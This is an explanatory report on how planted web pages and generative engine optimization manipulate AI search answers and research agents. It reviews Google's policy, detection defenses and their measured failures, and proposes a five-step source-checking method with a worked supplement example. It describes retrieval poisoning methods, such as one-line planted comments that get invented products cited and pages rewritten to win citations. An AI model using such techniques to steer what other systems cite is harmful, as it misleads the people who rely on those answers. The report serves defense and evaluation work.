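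A rater who prefers more links and higher support scores might choose the report with worse sources. Seo and colleagues found that as the number of citations per answer rose, the share of citations that misrepresented their sources fell from 35% to 28%, but the share from unsuitable sources rose from 22% to 31%. They compared different answers, so the result doesn't show that adding citations to a given report makes its sources worse. None of these studies observed paid raters comparing long reports, so it is unclear how often they make this mistake.

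### Do warnings and AI assistance help?

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) measured how several forms of help from an AI fact-checking assistant affected raters' accuracy. When raters saw the assistant's verdict with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than without help on the examples the assistant got wrong. Search results alone and a debate format had no clear effect, whether the assistant was right or wrong, possibly because raters ignored them. Raters might also rely too much on a support score, since it is a machine's verdict too, but the experiment didn't test this.

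Warnings within an answer can make people more cautious. Li and Aral highlighted some statements in green, to show that Google had found similar content, and others in orange, to show that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average on a seven-point scale. People trusted answers with only orange highlighting 0.34 points less than those with both colors. Less trust may be appropriate when the evidence conflicts, but the experiment didn't measure whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones.

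Labels that identify AI-generated text can also lower trust. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports this effect in an experiment with a representative sample of UK adults. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which such labels made people trust even true headlines less. This evidence is only indirect for source warnings, because the labels describe how a text was made, not whether its publisher is credible.

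None of these experiments showed people credibility ratings for the cited pages, and none used planted pages. The bad links in the trust experiments were broken or irrelevant, so anyone who opened them could have seen the problem. A planted page is probably harder to recognize because it opens normally, covers the right topic and supports the claim.

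## What do search companies do about manipulated sources, and does it work?

Readers rarely open the links in an AI answer, and a planted page can look trustworthy to those who do. Search companies can act earlier by keeping such pages out of the answer. Google has explicitly banned attempts to manipulate its AI answers since May 2026, but there is little evidence so far that the ban works. In laboratory tests, simple filters missed planted text. A filter trained on examples kept most optimized pages out of answers, though it may also keep out honest pages.

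### Google's ban

Google used to define spam as web content meant to deceive users or to manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly". Its current policy covers any technique for getting content featured prominently, including "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses". The search consultant Lily Ray dates the change to May 15, 2026, in Search Engine Journal's *Prediction*. AI Overviews often cite pages that don't rank highly, so under the old definition, someone who planted a page to get it cited could have argued that they weren't trying to rank highly.

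Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google looks for violations with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action.

Several of the practices the policy describes fit the planted pages that researchers tested in 2026, including hidden text, spammy forum posts, and large numbers of pages that add nothing for users. Paid praise is harder to classify. Paying for a post with a link counts as link spam, unless the link carries a label that stops it from passing on ranking credit. If a magnesium seller pays five bloggers for reviews without links, that rule doesn't apply, and Google would have to rely on its general ban. Google publishes a guide to succeeding in its AI features, so it accepts some optimization. But as Search Engine Journal points out, nobody outside the company knows where it draws the line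 between earned and engineered mentions.

Another rule covers outside content that a site hosts mainly so that the content benefits from the site's ranking, such as a casino page on a medical site. The rule exempts forums and press-release services, where much planted material could appear. For users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Google imposes no manual penalty under this rule but may rank that part of the site separately from the rest.

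Google enforces its policies partly through spam updates. The June 2026 update rolled out worldwide in all languages from June 24 to 26, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (2026). The ban on manipulating AI answers was one of the policies it enforced, but Google hadn't said whether it would enforce that ban through special updates, its usual detection software or manual reviews. By October, Ray had counted four spam updates in 2026, compared with one in 2025. These counts don't show that planted pages are losing citations.

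### What Google and OpenAI say they check

Google describes further safeguards in a help page quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (2026). Google's systems are supposed to withhold an AI answer on a sensitive topic that lacks a reliable consensus, or on breaking news with little coverage. They also check the answer's claims against sources including top web results and Google's own database of facts.

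The first safeguard could help with data voids. If Google applied it strictly, a question about "slow-wave magnesium", a term that only the seller uses, would get no AI answer. The second, a citation check that uses more pages, can catch a false claim when good pages contradict it, but in a data void the top results may also be planted.

Earlier promises are a reason for caution. In 2024, AI Overviews drew ridicule for recommending glue in pizza sauce, advice that came from an old Reddit joke. 9to5Google quotes Google as saying it responded by limiting satire and by limiting user-generated content in answers that could give misleading advice. In December 2025, an AI Overview still treated a satirical Facebook post as fact. One failure doesn't prove that the limits were useless, but it shows that satire can get past them.

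In a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished, OpenAI said it takes steps to "detect, disrupt and expose" low-credibility sources and suspected covert influence. A Google spokesman said in the same article that the company's AI search features rely on ranking systems "honed for years" against tricks such as keyword stuffing. Neither company gave figures.

Defenses that work against traditional ranking spam may not stop manipulation aimed at the language model. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of working AI search engines in which the search stage removed the spam, but the manipulation still succeeded.

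### Has enforcement changed what gets cited?

The closest thing to a measurement is a study of "self-ranking" lists, in which a company publishes a list of the best products in its field and puts its own first. Ray (2026), in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, collected AI Overviews for 100 business queries of the form "best [category]" on three dates between April and June 2026. Citations of self-ranking lists fell by 38%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. Answers that cited such a list left the company that published it out of their recommendations 83% of the time.

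This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the ban caused the drop. The study period included a broad update to Google's ranking in May, and AI Overviews often change their sources even without enforcement. Comparing other kinds of pages over the same period would help separate these causes. The 83% may not reflect a spam filter either, since a language model could discount self-praise without one. Rijo notes that Ray also has a commercial interest in the subject, because she works for companies that Google has penalized.

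Other data conflict with this finding. According to Growth Memo, a newsletter about search, an unannounced Google update in mid-January seemed to hurt such lists in ordinary results. But data it cites from the analytics company Peec showed no matching drop in citations by ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot or Google's AI products. Both findings could be right if, later in the spring, Google changed how its AI Overviews treat these lists.

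A later observation suggests that AI citations can fall along with search rankings. During Google's November 2026 core update, Ray tracked sections of six websites that repeated one template across thousands of pages. Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* (2026) reports that their search visibility fell quickly and that she saw similar drops in their AI citations. But she picked sites that were already falling and didn't name them, so the example can't show how much spam the update missed.

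OpenAI buys copies of Google's search results, according to court filings that Mint describes, so Google's enforcement might also affect ChatGPT. The effect is probably limited, because Jiang and colleagues found little overlap between ChatGPT's citations and Google's results.

### Blocking whole sites

Researchers can test defenses more directly, because they know which pages they altered. The simplest defense is to remove every page from sites where anyone can post during retrieval. Zhang and colleagues, who got invented products into research reports by altering single pages, tried this on the agent Co-STORM by blocking eight domains. It stopped their attack because the agent never received the comments that mentioned the products.

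They then measured the cost by running all 176 of their questions with and without the block.

| Average per question | No block | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources (0 to 1) | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The paper's abstract says that blocking degrades the reports, but the quality score fell by only about 1%. The team argues that this score mostly reflects how well the model writes, and that neither measure captures what a first-person account adds. That is plausible, but then the case for serious damage rests more on argument than on data. Some of the loss also seems avoidable, because Co-STORM didn't search for replacements when it lost a page, and another agent could.

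A fixed list also wouldn't have stopped Thomas Germain's article about hot dogs, which was on a personal website, and it wouldn't stop a planted page on a publishing platform that isn't on the list.

### Weighing sources against each other

A system can give a site less weight instead of banning it. RA-RAG, which Hwang and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates how reliable each source is by cross-checking its information against other sources. It then picks sources that are both reliable and relevant to the question, and chooses the answer by a vote weighted by each source's reliability.

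The arithmetic of weighted voting shows why this can help. If sources make their mistakes independently, the best weight for a source that is right with probability p on yes-or-no questions is:

weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A health agency that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a blog that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. It would take eight such blogs to outvote the agency.

The method's weak point is its estimate of p, which can be wrong when sources copy each other, a known problem in truth discovery. If one magnesium seller owns eight blogs that agree on every question, the blogs may look more accurate than the agency that keeps contradicting them. The method therefore needs a way to detect copies or some sources whose reliability is already known.

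GRADA (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reranks the retrieved pages and, as Li and colleagues summarize it, uses the relations among them to do so. The idea is that planted text often closely resembles the question but has little in common with the other pages, so GRADA ranks pages that resemble the others above outliers.

This should work best against a single planted page among many honest ones. Thirteen posts from the same vendor would resemble and support one another, and in a data void there may be no honest pages to compare them with. The method could also demote a page because it is the only one that reports a new result correctly.

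A related method, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a planted passage can't affect how the model reads the others. If the combining step keeps only what several passages support, it would remove an invented restaurant from a report on where to eat, but also a real one that only one reviewer mentioned.

### Screening the text

A finer filter would remove the planted comment and keep the rest of the page. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such comments could be detected by their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Earlier attacks often used garbled strings of words, which have high perplexity. The team ran three perplexity-based detectors on 300 excerpts containing planted text and 300 ordinary excerpts of similar length.

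The planted text was more fluent than normal forum writing, so a filter that removes unpredictable text would delete real comments and keep the planted ones. Reversing the filter wouldn't help much. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.675, meaning that, given one excerpt of each kind, it would pick out the planted one about two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing.

Asking a language model to judge each excerpt might work better. The team calculated that this would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls if the agents screened only user-generated pages, and 33% to 61% if they screened everything. The paper doesn't test how accurate this screening would be, so it doesn't support Search Engine Journal's report that this defense failed too.

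A screen for planted comments would have to be very accurate, because most comments are honest. If one comment in 1,000 were planted, a screen that caught 90% of planted comments and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones would remove 90 planted comments and 1,998 honest ones from every 100,000. Only about 4% of the comments it removed would be planted. Many of the honest ones might be recommendations from people who liked a product. A smaller, cheaper classifier would have the same problem, and Zhang and colleagues add that nobody has yet built the labeled dataset needed to train one.

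### Checking the finished report

The last chance to catch planted text is after the agent has written its report. Zhang and colleagues compared each report that named an invented product with the report the same agent wrote for the same question when no text was planted. On a common measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, these pairs averaged 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent. Pairs of clean reports on different questions within a topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80. A filter that looks for unusual reports would therefore miss the manipulated ones.

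This is a narrow test. Two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions, so the result is unsurprising. A real service also wouldn't have a clean copy to compare against. The test shows that one extra sentence barely changes a report as a whole, but it doesn't show that a check of individual claims would fail.

### A filter trained on rewritten pages

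Li and colleagues got much better results with GEO Defender, a defense that learns from examples. They collected questions with ten web pages each and rewrote one page per question using seven published GEO methods, including the original one by Aggarwal and colleagues. The rewrites were supposed to keep the page's facts and change only their presentation. They built the defense with 36 examples from three of the methods and tested it on 616 examples from all seven.

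The first part of the defense adjusts the reranker, which decides which five of the ten pages the language model sees. In training, it gets three pages for a question: an original page, the rewritten version of that page, and another ordinary page. It learns to rank both ordinary pages above the rewritten one. To track the changes, the team converts the ranking scores for a question into shares that add up to 100% and calculates for each page:

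r = ln(share after training ÷ share before training)

If a rewritten page's share falls from 30% to 3%, r is −2.3. Training lowers r for rewritten pages relative to ordinary ones. It also penalizes any difference in r between the two ordinary pages, so that the defense doesn't change their order.

The second part is a library of written advice that goes into the language model's prompt. Another model builds the library by comparing cases where the defense worked with cases where it failed because the answer used the rewritten page or ignored too many good ones, and then adding, refining, merging or removing entries. Each entry may describe signs of manipulation, describe honest pages that show similar signs, or explain how to keep enough sources to answer the question.

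The table shows averages for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column compares how much the answers used the ordinary pages with how much they used them when no page had been rewritten.

| Defense | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
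| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

With GPT-5.5, each part alone cut use of the rewritten page from 45% to about 10%, and together they cut it to 5%. But the library alone also cut use of ordinary pages from 90% to 78%. The defense mostly worked against the four GEO methods not used to develop it, although results varied more for two of them. A library built with one model also worked for the others.

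The 94.1% measures total use of honest pages, so it doesn't mean that only 5.9% of them were wrongly rejected. An answer that drops one honest page and uses another more can still score well. The score can exceed 100%, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which account for most of the average gain. A false-alarm rate would measure the share of honest pages that the defense excluded.

The 6.2% is also easy to misread, because it counts every use of the rewritten page, including uses the original would have received. If answers would have used the original 40% of the time, a defense that only canceled the benefit of rewriting would bring the figure back to 40%. A drop to 6% would mean the defense had nearly banned the page.

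### Why one defense worked and the others didn't

The only filter both studies tried, based on perplexity, failed against planted comments and rewritten pages. Li and colleagues trained their defense on the kind of manipulation it would face, while Zhang and colleagues used general-purpose tools.

The manipulation also differed. A GEO method rewrites a whole page, which gives a trained reranker plenty of text to find a pattern in. Zhang and colleagues added only a line to someone else's page. A reranker that detected the line could only demote the whole page, including its honest comments. GEO Defender also always had nine ordinary pages to use instead, which an agent in a data void doesn't have.

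Neither result shows what would happen once manipulators adapt. The seven GEO methods are designed to win citations, not to get past this defense. Li and colleagues have published their code, so a GEO company could use it to test its pages before posting them.

The studies also define the problem differently. The planted comments recommended things that didn't exist, while the rewritten pages were supposed to stay accurate. Some of those rewrites might be acceptable under the four tests Martinez proposes for separating optimization from manipulation. A health agency that moves its main finding to the top of its page and adds a real statistic makes the same kind of change, and GEO Defender could rank the page lower for it.

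### What filtering costs honest publishers

Blocking or demoting forums removes knowledge that official sources may not have, such as how long it really takes to cancel a subscription. Domain-level rules are also too crude for forums, because moderation quality varies within a site. Zhang and colleagues cite research on Reddit in which well-organized communities did more to moderate misinformation, while others kept voting up material from low-credibility sources. Established moderation can also fail badly, as when one editor of the Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade.

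Filters based on past performance favor established publishers. A common way to estimate accuracy from a short record is:

(correct claims + 1) ÷ (claims checked + 2)

A new site with three correct claims out of three scores 80%, while an old one with 95 out of 100 scores 94%. The caution is reasonable, since three claims are too few to judge a site by, but it puts careful new sites at a disadvantage. Google similarly presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its domain, which helps large sites and anyone who manages to plant a page on one.

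Enforcement mistakes may also hurt small publishers more. Ray writes in Search Engine Journal that dozens of sites which had only experimented with borderline tactics lost almost as much visibility as outright spam sites. Google lets site owners appeal manual actions, but a business that depends on search traffic may lose customers while it waits.

When a filter rewards a signal, publishers have a reason to fake it. Health checklists give credit for a named, qualified author, and some publishers now invent such authors. In guidance from autumn 2026, Google calls this deception and mentions made-up names, false credentials and AI-generated portraits. Checking whether an author exists takes more work than checking whether a page names one.

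If self-ranking lists stop working, companies can pay to appear on someone else's list. Growth Memo argues that Google can't detect such payments because they happen in private. According to Mint, the search marketing firm First Page Sage already places claims about its clients on other websites. To get a client's hot tub recommended, it might put a phrase such as "highest-rated for sciatica" on at least ten sites, most of which belong to its other clients. A filter that discounts what companies write about themselves would miss these statements, because each one appears on another company's site.

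## What should a checker test besides support?

Search companies' filters let some manipulated pages through, and someone who receives a finished report can't change those filters. But a reviewer, whether a person or a language model that writes critiques, can still examine the cited pages. Besides checking whether each page supports its claim, the reviewer can ask five questions, in this order:

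1. Who published the page, and what do they gain if readers believe it?
2. Is this type of source good enough for this claim?
3. Can the reviewer trace the page's own evidence?
4. Are the sources that agree independent of one another?
5. Does a fresh search find evidence against the claim?

Doing the checks in this order saves work. A reviewer needs to know who published a page before judging whether it is suitable, and has to trace each page's evidence to see whether two pages share it. The fresh search comes last because by then the reviewer knows which brand names and phrases come from the people promoting the claim, and can leave them out of the query.

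Whether a source is suitable depends on the claim as well as the subject. Seo and colleagues rated types of publisher by subject, but a magnesium seller's blog is a good source for the price of its capsules and a poor one for their effect on sleep. A checker can also trace the evidence by following a page's references back to whoever produced that evidence, such as the team that ran a trial. If the references lead only to an unnamed "study", the claim may still be true, but readers have only the publisher's word for it.

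### Leaving the page

Readers can't easily learn who is behind a page from the page itself, because the publisher decides what it shows. Professional fact-checkers instead use lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar site after a quick look and opening new browser tabs to find out what others say about it. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) described this habit in *Lateral Reading* after watching ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites.

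In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is a professional association with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has an estimated 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's site has an official-looking logo and the motto "Best for Children". Participants earned two points for describing a site specifically and correctly, one for describing it vaguely and none for reaching a wrong conclusion.

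| Group | Average score for the College's site | Average score for the Academy's site |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Students | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable, while most students chose the College's. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page, then searched for the College's name and learned about the split on Wikipedia. Historians and students tended to stay on the site and judge it by what they found there.

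Many automated checks make the same mistake of examining only the cited page. A rubric for single pages would not uncover the College's history, and neither would a support check.

The study was small, and the task suited the fact-checkers' method because other people had written a lot about the College. Lateral reading would reveal less about a new supplement company that nobody has written about.

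### Can people learn the habit?

Lessons in lateral reading seem to help, but the benefits vary and may not last. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), high school teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months, and their students became significantly better at judging the credibility of online content.

Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to assess sources. Lateral reading had an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average trained person would do better than about 71% of untrained people. Lateral reading's lead over the other methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.093), and results varied so much that a new study of it could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a very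 large positive one. Across all methods, the average effect was 0.51 on how people searched and 0.29 on how they judged credibility, so people may search better without judging much better.

Brief lessons have a weaker record. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomized trial with 2,666 German adults. Training in either lateral reading or searching for a specific claim brought small improvements, some too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, even the untrained group had improved, as had the others, and the differences between groups were no longer statistically distinguishable. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) reports that short lessons had no long-term effect on 459 Swedish students.

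A critique-writing model's prompt can include the instructions every time, so the model doesn't have to remember a lesson. But these experiments tested people, so they don't show how well a model would follow the instructions.

### Can a language model rate the publisher?

The easiest approach is to ask a model how credible a site is. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) tested this with 7,523 news sites. The 2025 revision covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o. Each model received only a site's domain name and rated its credibility from 0 to 1, or answered −1 if it had no information about the site.

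On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with those of human experts, but 0.79 with one another. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a rating is right. If these figures behave like ordinary correlations, averaging all nine models would raise the correlation with experts only to about 0.55:

0.50 × √(9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.79)) = 0.55

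Some errors came from confusing one organization's site with another's. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Larger models more often declined to rate sites they didn't know, while smaller ones made more errors. Declining is more useful to a reviewer than a wrong rating because it shows where to search.

Models have done better in tests on well-known outlets. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) found that three models' ratings of 47 American and German outlets were consistently close to those of experts. The models may partly have been repeating the expert ratings, since 1.8% of GPT-OSS 120B's explanations named one of the rating sources used in the study. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between a model's assessment of news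 brands and the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check. The two differed most on the *Daily Mail*, which the model assessed as mildly credible and Media Bias/Fact Check rated low.

Little-known and new sites are harder to rate for credibility, and planted pages can easily appear on them. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to sort 60 news sites into low, medium and high credibility from what it already knew. Half the sites were new, and half were older sites with only recent articles in the sample. The model was right 55.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

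The team's own system was right 92% of the time without knowing the sites' names. It uses a language model to check each article against Google results and to look for political bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. It combines the results into a rating for the site, giving more weight to recent articles. In a broader test, GPT-5.5 was simply shown up to five articles per site and was right only 58.9% of the time.

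The team's system had an advantage in the comparison because it had learned from 240 other sites how Media Bias/Fact Check assigns its three grades, while GPT-5.5 had to guess the boundaries between them. The system also needs enough articles from a site to rate it well. It rated Fox News as highly credible after seeing one neutral, accurate article, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates the site low. All the mistakes in the team's error analysis were on sites with fewer than eight articles. A reviewer who has read only the cited page should therefore be slow to judge the whole site.

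Writing style may also affect how models rate credibility. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, found patterns in how three models associate credibility with particular linguistic features. If wording alone can raise a rating, a publisher can copy that wording to appear more credible.

### Writing a background check

A model can write a short profile of the publisher's owner, funding, political leaning and past errors instead of giving a score. In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) had eight models write such profiles for 200 news outlets, first from memory and then with a stored collection of 21,921 web documents. They compared the results with facts from Media Bias/Fact Check's volunteer-written profiles.

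Even with the documents, no model matched more than 30% of the facts. GPT-5 mini's profiles matched 27.8%, conflicted with 5.5%, and neither confirmed nor contradicted the remaining two-thirds. The documents raised the share of matching facts by at most about three percentage points. The measure also doesn't count any true facts that a model included but the volunteers left out.

The profiles therefore leave out much more than they get wrong. A reviewer can check a tie that a profile includes, such as a supplement company's ownership of a review site, but when a profile includes no such tie, the model may have missed one.

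### Does the answer mention the interest?

Even when a reviewer finds a commercial interest, the report may have handled it properly. A sentence beginning "according to the company that sells it" tells readers what they need to know. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a way to record whether an answer leaves out an interest that matters. For each source, the reviewer makes four judgments, each scored 1 for yes or 0 for no:

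- relationship (I): does the source have a tie to the subject of the question?
- adoption (A): does the answer adopt the source's claim?
- materiality (M): does the tie affect how a reader should take the claim?
- disclosure (D): does the answer disclose the tie adequately?

omission = I × A × M × (1 − D)

The result is 1 only if a material tie exists, the answer relies on the source's claim, and the answer doesn't mention the tie. If the reviewer can't settle one of the four judgments, the result is "unresolved", so a failed search for an owner doesn't count as proof of independence.

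Each of the four judgments can be yes, no or unresolved, so there are 81 combinations. One is an omission, 15 are not, and the 65 with at least one unresolved judgment are left unresolved. This rule is stricter than logic requires, because a single "no" rules out an omission. Accepting that shortcut would cut the unresolved combinations from 65 to 15 but make the records less complete.

Zhou and colleagues tested the checker's logic by writing software that applies the rule and giving it artificial records with the judgments already filled in. The software handled all 81 combinations correctly and rejected 192 deliberately faulty records. But it would accept a wrong judgment in the right format, so the test doesn't show whether people or models can find hidden ties, whether reviewers would agree on which ties matter, or how often real answers omit them.

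### A supplement recommendation, from start to finish

Suppose a report recommends "slow-wave magnesium", the name a seller invented for its capsules, because it "helps people fall asleep 20 minutes faster". The report cites three pages for this:

- the seller's blog, which describes a trial in which 40 customers fell asleep 20 minutes faster
- a comment on a health forum by someone who reports the same improvement
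- a review site that ranks the capsules first and repeats the figure

A support check passes all three citations, so the claim scores 100%. The first four further tests produce a different picture.

| Test | Seller's blog | Forum comment | Review site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Publisher and interest | Sells the capsules | Undecided: anonymous account | Earns a commission on sales, according to a note on the site |
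| Suitable for a health claim | No | No | No |
| Traceable evidence | Undecided: no published report of the trial | One person's experience, which nobody can check | Leads back to the blog |
| Independence | Source of the figure | Undecided: could be a customer or the seller | Copies the blog's wording |

The publisher test shows that two of the three sources profit if readers buy the capsules. The suitability test shows that none of the pages is strong enough for a health claim, though the forum comment might be useful for a question about taste. Tracing the evidence leads to a trial that no outsider can inspect. The trial's description also mentions no comparison group, so the customers might have slept better without the capsules.

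The independence test reduces the three citations to one source, or two if the commenter is a real customer.

For the final test, the reviewer searches for "slow-wave magnesium" and finds five more pages with the same figure. The reviewer then searches for "magnesium" and "sleep" without the brand name and finds a national health agency that calls the evidence weak. The agency hasn't studied these capsules, so its page doesn't prove the claim false, but it gives the reader a reason for doubt that the original report left out.

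The reviewer still doesn't know whether the trial took place, the commenter is genuine or the capsules work, so a fair critique would not call the claim false. It could say that the 20-minute figure comes from an unpublished trial described by the seller, that the review site copied it, and that a health agency considers the evidence for magnesium weak. The report should then drop the recommendation or explain all this to the reader.

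Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, the report makes two omissions, because it adopted the claim made by the blog and the review site without mentioning either source's interest. The forum comment is unresolved. Disclosing both interests would correct the omissions but would not strengthen the evidence for the capsules.

### When the search finds the same pages

A fresh search can return the same manipulated pages as the original one. Zhang and colleagues found that rewording a question often didn't lead research agents to new pages. A model that critiques a report using the same search tool as the report's author may find the same manipulated pages and treat them as confirmation.

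According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* (2017), some historians and students left a page to search for outside information but clicked indiscriminately on high-ranking links. The fact-checkers practiced "click restraint": they looked over the results before opening one. Click restraint helps only if the results include a good page. In a data void, the reviewer has to change the query, for example by searching for the active ingredient instead of the brand, or for the company's owner. The reviewer can also look where a seller can't easily publish, such as a health agency's website.

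Finding no rebuttal to a claim is stronger evidence that the claim is true when the subject is widely studied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search on a widely studied drug would find a rebuttal to 90% of false claims and to no true ones. Finding no rebuttal then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 10 (1 ÷ 0.1). For a new brand name, where perhaps 5% of false claims have a rebuttal, the same result multiplies the odds by only about 1.05 (1 ÷ 0.95). The checker should record what the search covered as well as what it found.

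### When ratings disagree

Professional raters mostly agree about news sites. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.81 between the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard. The public is more divided. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found that the models matched experts' views more closely than those of political groups, and that for American outlets they came closest to the center-left.

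Prompts can also shift a model's ratings. When Yang and Menczer told models to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, the models favored sources that leaned the same way. Without such instructions, all nine models had a liberal bias. Political wording in a reviewer's own prompt might have a similar effect, but the experiment tested only assigned roles.

A critique can avoid some of these disputes by giving the facts behind a rating, such as that a review site earns commissions or that a blog never published its trial. Readers can check these facts even if they distrust the rater. For a disputed outlet, the reviewer can name the rater and look for the same fact in another source.

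### What to check first

Running every test on every citation would take too long. Nichols and colleagues cite an estimate that a journalist may need a full day to verify one claim. A quick look at the publisher takes much less time. The fact-checker who looked up the College returned to its article after 80 seconds, and at that rate 40 publishers would take about 53 minutes. A model that ran five searches per publisher, as Nichols and colleagues did to build their collection, would need 200 searches.

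The reviewer can spend most of the effort on claims that would change the report's conclusion if they were wrong. In a report on sleep, the magnesium recommendation deserves all five tests, while a sentence about how many hours adults usually sleep may need only a quick look at the publisher. Grouping pages by owner saves time because what the reviewer learns about a seller applies to every page it controls. Checking only suspicious claims could miss well-made planted pages, which are designed not to look suspicious. Adding a few randomly chosen claims gives the reviewer some chance of catching these pages.
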